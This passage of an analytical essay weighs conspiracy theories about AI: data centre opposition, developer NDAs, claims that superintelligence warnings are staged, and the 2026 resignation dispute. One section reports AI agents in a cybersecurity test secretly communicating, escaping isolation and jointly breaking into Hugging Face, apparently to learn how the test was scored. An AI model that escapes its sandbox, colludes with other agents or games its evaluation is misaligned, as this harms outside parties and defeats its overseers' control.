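Most opponents of data centres cite practical concerns rather than secret plots. In March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. When Gallup asked opponents in April to explain why in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned effects on local life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs, including higher utility bills. Pollution, including noise, was mentioned by 16 percent. The most common words in opponents' answers to the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* were "water", "resources" and "environment".

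The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition has also grown, from 49 to 61 percent in the four months to July. Neither survey's published summary gives the number of people who suspect a hidden purpose. Some might be among the opponents who told Gallup they had a general worry about AI, but they can't be a large part of the total.

The conspiracy theories are easier to find on Facebook. Sharon Goldman, a Fortune reporter who follows several groups opposed to data centres, found posts that called the buildings "surveillance centers", "military bases" and tools for "population control". In *Anthropic's SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows* (2026), she also describes a claim that Nvidia is secretly installing small data centres outside new homes to "implant" people. Goldman writes that such posts have begun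 to drown out the real grievances in some of these groups, though this is her impression, not a count.

Surveillance does run on data centres. The US immigration agency is paying the software company Palantir 30 million dollars for a surveillance platform, according to a Wired report cited by the AI Now Institute. Palantir is a partner of Amazon's cloud business. DeWeese also quotes Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, who predicted in 2024 that citizens would behave well "because we are constantly recording and reporting everything". People have good reasons to fear that more computing power will mean more surveillance.

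Concern about surveillance becomes a conspiracy explanation when people claim that surveillance is the real reason for building data centres and that everything else is a cover story. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) DATA CENTER BACKLASH*, the newsletter writer lloydmillerus argues that talk of water and energy distracts from this "main issue", because legitimate AI doesn't need gigantic data centres. The evidence is against that claim about need. Companies have an ordinary reason to build when their paying customers want more than they can supply. Anthropic, for example, agreed to use Musk's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which reportedly holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, after subscribers had complained about its chatbot's usage limits.

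A more careful version avoids this problem. goldenorder writes in *AI Data Centers* that digital identity schemes, digital currencies and behavioural tracking come from different organisations and have no common blueprint, but all need data centres. This is a prediction about what governments and companies will do with cheap computing power, not a conspiracy theory as defined here, because it involves no joint plan. Surveillance laws may show whether it was right. To refute the stronger version, an independent auditor could check who uses a data centre and for what. Customers' bills and electricity records would show whether most of its capacity went to work that the owner couldn't explain.

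Some of this material is spread for profit. Alethea's *How state actors and AI slop are amplifying data center revolt* reports that Facebook pages with names such as "Life in Oklahoma" and "Only in Montana" post AI-generated images against data centres and are run by administrators in Bangladesh. 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti-Data Center Slop With AI* describes hundreds of such pages. Alethea also found that the Russian state broadcaster RT had shared clips of Tucker Carlson claiming that data centres are for "micromanaging" the population. Alethea sells protection against influence campaigns, so it has an interest in making them look dangerous.

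Supporters of data centres have a theory of their own, that China is behind the opposition. Kaur reports in *To Silicon Valley, anything could be a 'psyop'* that the venture capitalist Garry Tan called the debate "a documented psyop". The investor Kevin O'Leary, who had planned a huge data centre in Utah, said on Fox Business that the Chinese government was fuelling protests. Fox News later apologised on air and said there was no evidence for his claim.

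This theory also has some basis in fact. OpenAI found accounts linked to China that had used ChatGPT to make images opposing data centres, and X found about 200 suspected Chinese accounts posting on the subject, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). But OpenAI saw no sign that the images had reached a wide audience. A few hundred accounts also can't explain why seven in ten Americans don't want to live near a data centre. An analyst at the research company Graphika told Wired that Americans lead the online opposition, in an article reproduced as *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much" (Michigan Public, *The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026).

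### Secrecy that was real

In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that banned them for life from criticising the company. The agreements also banned them from mentioning the ban. People who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had left without signing. After the report, OpenAI apologised, said that it had never taken back anyone's shares, and released former employees from the ban.

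Data centre developers have used secrecy even more widely. In Virginia, 25 of 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Abigail Whittington heard that a data centre might come to Shreveport, Louisiana, and asked her mayor and state legislators about it. None gave her an answer, because all had signed NDAs, according to Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026).

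A beekeeper elsewhere in Louisiana, who had many unanswered questions about a 300-acre site near him, concluded that "there's something rotten in Denmark" (Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, 2026). He didn't say what he thought was wrong. People in his position could suspect a bad deal for taxpayers or a plan to control the population, and officials who have signed an NDA can't share the details that would help them judge between these explanations.

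Developers have ordinary reasons for these nondisclosure agreements. Secrecy helps them get land and subsidies on better terms and make locations compete with each other, according to Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026). Money is enough to explain the secrecy, though the motive isn't innocent, since residents pay for the subsidies.

Such secrecy is weak evidence that any one data centre has a hidden purpose, because NDAs are common. In Virginia, about 81 percent of localities with data centre projects had them. Suppose that nearly all of these projects are ordinary, and that a secret surveillance centre would always come with an NDA. Under Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating beliefs, learning that a project has an NDA multiplies the odds that it is a secret surveillance centre by the probability of an NDA if it is one, divided by the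 probability if it is not. That ratio is 1/0.81, or about 1.23. Somebody who had put the chance at 1 percent should raise it to about 1.2 percent.

OpenAI's exit agreements matter more, because they weaken the argument that somebody would have exposed a real plot by now. If there is a 90 percent chance that an insider would expose a plot when everyone is free to speak, silence cuts the odds of a plot to a tenth of what they were. If the agreements reduce the chance of exposure to 50 percent, silence only halves the odds. Someone who learns about the agreements should therefore put the odds of a plot five times as high as when they thought everyone was free to speak. But the silence is still evidence against a plot, and the agreements don't show what, if anything, the company was hiding.

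OpenAI's agreements banned people from mentioning the agreements, and anyone who did risked losing savings, but journalists still obtained them. People hiding a superintelligence or a murder would have to keep a far worse secret, often for longer and with more reasons to reveal it.

Real concealment also damages trust, which these calculations leave out. A company that has misled people once can't expect them to believe its next denial, even if it is true. They may instead trust whoever seems to have warned them, but someone who was right that OpenAI was gagging former staff can still be wrong that it has already built superintelligence.

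### How each theory would explain a delayed model

Suppose that an AI company announces a two-month delay to its next model because safety tests found a problem. Each of the four theories can explain the delay, and each could have explained the opposite just as easily:

| Theory | If the company delays the model | If the company releases it on time |
|---|---|---|
| The finished machine is being hidden | The model is superintelligent, so the company is keeping it | The public gets a weakened copy |
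| Insiders are silenced | An employee tried to raise the alarm, and the company needs time to stop them | The company has already silenced anyone who would object |
| Jobs are being destroyed on purpose | The government needs time to prepare the state income | The planned layoffs can begin |
| Data centres serve a concealed purpose | The security services are using the model first | Users will now hand over their data |

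Under Bayes' rule, a theory that makes two outcomes equally likely gains no support from either. A believer may still feel that the news confirms the theory, because they explain only the outcome that happened and don't notice that the theory could have explained the other one equally well.

The ordinary explanation is that the tests found a real problem, for example that the model helped people break into computers. This explanation can be tested. If it is true, the company should be able to describe the problem, at least in outline, and outside testers with access should find it too. The released model should refuse requests that the earlier version accepted, or have some other new safeguard. It should be better than the previous model by a normal amount, and the delay should cost the company some sales. If the company released an unchanged model after two months and never explained what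 it had fixed, people would have good reason to doubt this explanation.

Even then, trouble with training or a shortage of chips would be a more likely explanation than a plot. If training went badly, the model should disappoint its users, and if the company lacks chips, customers should face usage limits at launch. In either case the company would have lied about the reason, as companies sometimes do to avoid embarrassment. Believers in a hidden superintelligence could also make their theory testable by naming a date by which the machine should have given its owner a clear lead over its rivals.

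## The claim that the warnings are staged, and the dispute of September 2026

A common theory is that somebody is staging the warnings about superintelligence to manipulate the public. Its believers think AI companies say too much, whereas people who believe in hidden machines and silenced insiders think the companies say too little. The theory was circulating years before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and the accusations against the companies differ considerably between versions.

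### Three versions of the claim

The mildest version treats the warnings as advertising, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Critics on the left made this argument early. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two other researchers, who had written a well-known critique of language models, answered in a joint statement that the letter spread fear and hype and ignored the people AI was already harming, but they did not allege a plot.

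In a second version of the claim, the companies want rules that shut out their rivals. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. That October, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying to keep AI under the control of a few companies. Meta was giving its models away for anyone to download, so it stood to lose from such rules.

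David Sacks, an investor who spent a year as President Trump's "AI czar" and still advises him, has made the same argument since at least October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to capture its regulators. He repeated it on his podcast, *All-In*, on 21 August 2026. Altman and Amodei had supported a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-run body that polices American stockbrokers. According to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), Sacks replied that such a regulator would really be a government agency that had to approve each model before release, and that it would protect the leading companies from competition.

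The mechanism is sound in principle. Suppose getting a model approved costs 20 million dollars. That is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns 20 billion dollars a year, but 40 percent for one that earns 50 million. Delay also hurts a small company more if it has only one product.

In the third version, a funded network produces the alarm. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks calls this network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and says it includes former Biden officials. "Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.

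The funding is real, and much of it is public. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding an institute that paid the salaries of AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. ControlAI pays popular YouTube creators to make videos about the danger.

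Opponents of tougher AI rules also have plenty of money. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks has endorsed an operation with more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda in the 2026 midterm elections and punish candidates who favour tougher rules. If funding alone were enough to make a message a psyop, this campaign would be one too.

The theory has supporters on both sides of American politics. Jim Stewartson, who calls the warnings psychological manipulation, has spent years writing against Trump's movement. People on the left tend to suspect the companies of using fear to impress investors and distract from present harms, while people on the right more often suspect them of wanting a powerful regulator. Believers in the first version therefore want the government to control the companies more tightly, and believers in the second want it to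 leave them alone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

By September 2026, the public had evidence from a real incident as well as forecasts. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. In August, an independent investigation by METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

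The attack showed a large group of agents breaking out of a test and working together against an outside company, though it doesn't show that AI will try to kill anyone. It is also hard to reconcile with the theory that the warnings are staged, because Hugging Face is the main host of the freely downloadable models that the supposed campaign is meant to destroy, and so would be unlikely to take part.

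### From 8 to 18 September

On Tuesday 8 September, Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation on X. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, with only the last four months at Anthropic. The next morning, Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported Evan Hubinger's reply backing Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

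On Wednesday 9 September, Senator Bernie Sanders promised his bill to pause AI development, and Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought the industry was sometimes too paranoid about China. Someone trying to make Anthropic look as bad as possible would be unlikely to make either remark.

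**Friday 11 September.** Sacks and his co-hosts devoted much of their next *All-In* episode to the reaction. They suggested the reaction was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to the growing threat to the companies from open-source AI.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build its own successors, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Altman backed the essay over the weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Elon Musk, who had taken Altman to court, supported it too. By then a second Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, had quit. *Second Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Quits* (Becker, 2026), on the conservative site RedState,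 presented the resignation as a red flag for AI.

On Monday 14 September, Trump posted repeatedly on Truth Social, calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". He wrote that "there is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", and that only China was happy about it. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes the posts at length. The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage at the *All-In* summit in Los Angeles. Huang put the call on speaker, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

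Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, posted his own warning that Monday. He believed that AI could kill everyone and that time might be running out to prevent it. He had left DeepMind in July, according to Daily Maverick's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026), so he waited until the subject was in the news to post his warning. He was still optimistic that AI could develop safely and now worked for BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people in AI safety, according to *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

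The psyop explanation spread through conservative media between Tuesday 15 and Friday 18 September. On Tuesday, Pinsker (2026) called "AI doomerism" a psyop in *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*. On Wednesday, Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. On Friday, Welborn (2026), in *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, reposted an editorial from the website Issues & Insights arguing that a story never becomes a hot topic by accident and that the panic therefore "can't be organic".

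### Interest

"Staged" can mean that the speakers gain from the warnings, planned them together, or don't believe them. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others, and only the third would make the danger a hoax.

The companies clearly do have a financial interest in looking powerful, because Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon has less to gain. He gave up his Anthropic shares but still has shares in OpenAI, so a warning that made AI companies look more valuable could help him. A pause like the one Sanders wanted would probably cost him much more than he would gain from such a warning.

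Sacks and Trump disagree about what regulation would do to the companies. Sacks says it would protect them. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Stan (2026) also highlighted this question in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. If Trump is right about the effect, the companies have no selfish reason to ask for rules, and their request is a sign that they are sincere.

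Sacks has more historical support on this point, because companies do sometimes ask for rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation. Smaller rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because it restricted the advertising they needed to catch up.

AI companies' lobbying is a better test of their motives than their public statements, and the record is mixed. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law while Altman was calling for global regulation. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047. A company that wanted strict rules to shut out rivals should have supported both. Anthropic did endorse a later California law, SB 53, but that law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than 500 million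 dollars in annual revenue, so it would do little to keep out start-ups. This record looks more like an effort to get acceptable rules than a plan to shut out competitors. Sacks's argument has more merit when applied to rules that would require licensing or approval before release.

If having an interest is a reason to discount a speaker, that also applies to people who dismiss the warnings. Huang sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, and Sacks and his co-hosts are technology investors. Basu reports that Sacks and another host sit on the president's science council, and that a third was being considered for a new White House AI post. In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that it considered a 90-day review of new models, but Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected.

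### Coordination

Some of the warnings were coordinated, mostly in the open. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. Amodei, Altman and Musk endorsed a slowdown under their own names. Campaigners organise to attract attention, as most people seeking a new law do.

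The more serious allegation is that Coxon's post was secretly organised. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, argues this in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members see AI as one of the greatest dangers. Goertzel first took Coxon's story at face value, but later concluded that Coxon had belonged to this network before he joined either company and that it helped him choose when to go public.

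Ten days later, Smith (2026) wrote in the RedState article *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* that a public relations firm had been involved, although Coxon had denied having outside help. If Coxon knowingly gave a false answer, readers have a reason to be more careful with his other claims about himself. The firm's involvement is much weaker evidence of insincerity. Suppose that 80 percent of sincere people who suddenly become famous get professional help, and so do 95 percent of insincere ones. Learning that Coxon had help would then raise the odds that he was insincere by only about a fifth (0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.19). It also matters whether the firm planned the post in advance or only handled the calls that followed.

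In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains the spread without assuming that anyone organised it. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In his account, the Hugging Face attack and AI's mathematical breakthroughs dried the ground during 2026, and Coxon dropped the next match without knowing what would happen. Smith's report, if right, makes Coxon's ignorance less certain, but the rest of Lambert's explanation doesn't depend on it.

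The Issues & Insights editorial contains good evidence against its own conclusion. To show that fear of AI is nothing new, the editorial board lists a 2023 statement by AI executives, a 2014 warning by Stephen Hawking and the 1965 novel *Dune*. If people have been worrying for 60 years, a sudden burst of worry after a real attack can be explained without anyone organising it. Staging also doesn't explain why some warnings get far less attention than others. Mrinank Sharma's similar warning in February got less than a hundredth of Coxon's views, and a network with a reliable method shouldn't have results that vary so much.

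Chughtai, who left in July and spoke in September, could have been following a plan, but could equally have seen that people were finally listening. To tell which, investigators would need messages from before 8 September in which the people concerned agreed on dates or wording.

### Deceit

A suspicious reader can make a fairly strong case that the warnings are staged. Two companies that are about to sell shares say their product could be powerful enough to end the world. Wealthy donors who fund the warnings have also invested in one of those companies. A researcher with ties to the same movement resigns, reaches 100 million people overnight and denies having help. Within a week, the chief executives of his former employers call for the government to step in. Yet the companies keep building the product, and on this view, anyone who really thought it might kill their children would stop.

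That last point is the best one, because actions are usually better evidence of belief than words. But the executives have long given a reason for building anyway. Altman wrote in a 2015 email to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for somebody other than Google to get there first. This reasoning may be self-serving, and it has helped create the race it was supposed to make safer, but a frightened person could still act on it. Some people who sincerely believe the warnings would also find it hard to give up a great deal of money and status.

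Altman's writing from the same year is evidence against deceit. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI product to advertise and no AI rivals to shut out. A view that someone expressed before it benefited them is unlikely to be made up, although people can stop believing a view and keep repeating it once it is useful to them.

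Many of the people who give these warnings also have little commercial reason to do so. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, is a university professor who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his OpenAI shares to remain free to criticise the company. Academics can gain fame and grants from alarming claims, and former employees can be wrong, but it is hard to see how the share price of OpenAI or Anthropic explains what these people say.

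Even Goertzel, who thinks the publicity was orchestrated, grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", and his evidence supports this. If Coxon was already afraid of AI before joining the companies, the popular story of a programmer who suddenly realized the danger is misleading. But he would also have believed in the danger for years, which makes it less likely that he was lying about it in September.

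Coxon accuses executives of hiding their fear from the press, which is the reverse of the psyop theory. Internal messages would be the best way to test both claims. It would prove deceit if executives told one another that the danger was nonsense while warning the public about it. Nobody has produced such messages, even though court cases have made years of OpenAI's internal correspondence public.

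The companies' interest is therefore real, and some of the coordination may have been hidden, but there is hardly any evidence that the speakers don't believe what they say. They could still be sincere and wrong, because members of a movement can frighten one another, perhaps more easily when they mostly meet other members.

Trump's posts don't treat the danger entirely as a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. If AI posed no danger, it wouldn't need a guardrail. Sacks is more consistent. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was up to the developers (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). On Fox News he argued that companies that see a risk can slow down by themselves, without new rules, according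 to a post on a conservative forum (SmokingJoe, 2026, *My interview with @IngrahamAngle last night*).

This is a fair challenge to the companies, but a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Slowing down together carries a legal risk. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors.

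### The comparison with climate science

RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) notes that Trump compared the warnings about AI with those about climate change, which he has also dismissed as a hoax despite the scientific evidence. According to Basu, he put the Russia investigation and his impeachments on the same list.

In both cases, the label moves the argument from the evidence to the motives of the people who present it. If those people are part of a plot, nobody has to examine a temperature record or a report on a break-in. The supposed plotters in both cases also work for rival institutions in several countries, which would make the secret hard to keep.

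The evidence, however, is very different. Climate scientists have measured the warming that has already happened and agree almost unanimously that people are causing it. Anyone who calls that a hoax has to explain away more than a century of temperature data. Extinction from AI is a forecast about machines that don't yet exist, and experts disagree widely about it. A reasonable person can therefore doubt the forecast but not the warming, although doubting a forecast is different from accusing the forecaster of fraud.

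The two industries have also behaved in opposite ways. Oil companies had a strong incentive to play down climate change. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes showed in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023) that ExxonMobil's own scientists had forecast warming accurately for decades while the company cast doubt on the science in public. In AI, the heads of leading companies are among those raising the alarm, so suspicion that the industry profits from the warning is more reasonable for AI than for climate. But ExxonMobil's executives deceived the public by reassuring it while their researchers worried, which is closer to what Coxon alleges than to what Sacks alleges.

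### Opinion and policy afterwards

Most Americans have not accepted the psyop theory. Only 26 percent called the leaders' warnings a marketing stunt in Politico's poll of 13–15 September, and a majority of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The poll began before the president's posts, so it can't measure their full effect. The gap between liberals and conservatives probably began to open before September. Basu reports that people inside the AI companies now fear that warnings of catastrophe will be seen as anti-Trump politics. If that happens, opinion on AI may depend on party loyalty as much as opinion on climate change does.

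Trump didn't change course. He announced the new White House AI position the weekend after the posts, and Chamath Palihapitiya, one of the *All-In* hosts, was among the people suggested for it. California treated the Hugging Face attack, which had prompted the alarm, as a real event when it sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Sacks again called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The proposal gives the theory some plausibility, since the government could use that power to block newcomers. Whether it would do so depends on details such as which companies the law covers and who runs the tests.

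Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly despite their 100 million dollars, while those in favour of safety rules did well. The article found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races, so the result does not show whether voters thought the warnings were staged. Strong AI legislation is now much more likely to pass Congress, but the president, who calls the danger a hoax, would still have to sign it.

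## Is the expectation of superintelligence itself a conspiracy theory?

Some critics call the expectation of superintelligence itself a conspiracy theory. The best-known argument for this is journalist Will Douglas Heaven's *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), written for an MIT Technology Review series on conspiracy theories. He calls AGI "a lot like a conspiracy theory" and treats superintelligence as a newer, grander name for the same idea.

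He adds that the analogy isn't perfect and that he doesn't mean to dismiss the field's real achievements. Some people who passed the article on were less careful. Genetic Literacy Project's repost, *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025), calls this fear "just another conspiracy theory" in its headline. Guillaud's French summary, *Intelligence artificielle générale* (2025), has a subtitle about the tech industry's "délire complotiste" (conspiracist delusion).

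### Heaven's four resemblances

Heaven's argument starts with the loose definition of AGI. Shane Legg, who suggested the term for a 2007 book and later co-founded DeepMind, told him that he hadn't had "an especially clear definition" in mind and had been thinking of a field of study more than a machine. Companies have since chosen definitions that suit them. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* contrasts OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that set the threshold at 100 billion dollars in profit. Heaven thinks nobody can debunk an idea whose definition keeps changing.

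This part of his case has grown stronger. In July 2026, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", which Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) disputes. Monroe (2026) complains in *The AGI Inquisition* that Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At the United Nations in September, President Trump proposed renaming the most advanced AI "super intelligence", according to Sinha (2026) in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*. If that name caught on, AI systems would be called superintelligent even if they hadn't improved.

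Heaven also objects that the predicted date for AGI keeps moving. When GPT-5 disappointed people in the summer of 2025, believers pushed their predictions back instead of doubting that AGI was possible. He compares this with a group in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. Jeremy Cohen, who studied the group, found that when members died, the others decided they must have done something wrong.

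Believers also talk as if they know something that outsiders don't. Heaven's example is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page manifesto from 2024 by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Heaven says nobody has been able to tell him what this secret knowledge is.

Insiders now have evidence that the public can't see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. But METR published its main conclusions and described what it had to leave out. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it didn't settle the matter even for the people who saw it.

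The last resemblance is the promise of salvation or doom. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all promised enormous abundance and signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, told Heaven that AGI becomes a kind of god for people who see no other route to a better life. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) likewise uses "eschatology", the religious term for beliefs about the end of the world.

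### Does the argument show a plot?

The expectation of superintelligence doesn't fit the definition of a conspiracy theory, because it involves no secret plot. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 is predicting what machines will be able to do, and the companies trying to build those machines say publicly that they are doing so. Heaven himself notes that believers don't accuse a hidden group of blocking AGI or withholding its secrets. The four similarities he describes are mostly about how people reason, which few scholarly definitions of conspiracy theories mention.

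Correct forecasts can have the same features. In 1932, the physicist Leo Szilard read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic bombs. The next year Ernest Rutherford, the most famous nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards and later gave his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He imagined both limitless energy and ruined cities, couldn't say when either would come, and believed, correctly, that he had seen something most experts had missed.

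Other expectations of technological change have turned out badly. Many investors in internet companies in 1999 had a vague idea of a transformed economy and pitied anyone who doubted it. The internet did transform the economy, but many of these investors lost their money because they were wrong about how soon it would happen and which companies would benefit. Since the 1950s, engineers have been promising fusion power within a few decades, and few people call these predictions a conspiracy theory.

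The idea's origin in fiction doesn't show that it is false. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the debate to the science fiction of the 1990s and call it "a scandal" that this dream still shapes the debate. That is a good reason to check whether people have borrowed details from novels without evidence. But Leo Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction also came partly from a novel, and it proved correct.

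Near the end of his article, Heaven suggests that the Silicon Valley leaders who promote AGI because they profit from it may be puppet masters after all. This is closer to a conspiracy theory than the expectation he criticises, although the leaders promote AGI in public. Monroe goes further and writes that the online attacks on prominent critics of AI come from fake accounts, "partly, surely orchestrated by corporates". That claim does allege a hidden plot, and supporting it would require evidence such as payments or shared instructions.

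### Who gains from the belief

In his December 2025 Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, describes how talk of superintelligence could serve AI companies. He writes that executives make themselves seem indispensable by warning of catastrophe, justify spending almost any amount of money by racing to build the machine first, and deflect democratic oversight by claiming to be the only responsible builders. He also finds the usual forecast of five to twenty years suspiciously convenient, because it is close enough to attract investment but too far away for anyone to be held to account.

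O'Sullivan's best evidence about motives is the fight over Altman's job in November 2023. OpenAI's board removed Altman over concerns about his honesty, but Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff threatened to follow, so the board gave way. O'Sullivan concludes that the companies set aside their talk of protecting humanity when it conflicts with profit.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) makes a similar case about policy. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people can use it to excuse almost any harm or expense. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has argued, for example, that the world should build more data centres despite their effect on the climate, because AI might solve climate change and humans won't organise themselves to do it. The institute also describes how the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing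 Initiative in the 1980s, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The initiative failed to meet its own goals.

These arguments show that companies benefit when people expect superintelligence, but not whether the expectation is true. Sunscreen makers profit from the true belief that sunlight causes skin cancer. A company that wants investment has a reason to promise AGI soon whether or not it is coming, so the promise by itself is weak evidence either way. O'Sullivan more or less accepts this when he writes that the fundamental question "isn't whether AGI is coming", but who benefits from making people believe it.

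For policy, however, it matters a great deal whether AGI is coming. Spending public money on preparing for superintelligence at the expense of underpaid content moderators is a bad mistake if it is fifty years away, but ignoring it would be a worse one if it is three years away. The harms to workers that O'Sullivan describes deserve attention in both cases, and in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, warnings about extinction didn't consistently distract the public from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test regulators, who have limited time and staff, so O'Sullivan's argument may hold better for governments than for the public.

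The history also counts against the stronger claim that the industry invented the danger. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls it "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". But Heaven quotes a 1951 radio talk in which the mathematician Alan Turing said people should expect machines "to take control" at some stage. In 2000, ten years before DeepMind existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded a non-profit that soon devoted itself to preventing an AI catastrophe. The companies have made the story much better known, and they recruited many people who grew up with it.

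### Can the expectation be refuted?

Nobody can refute the claim that superintelligence will arrive eventually, because there is always more time, but a prediction with a date can be checked. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and by 1985 he was clearly wrong.

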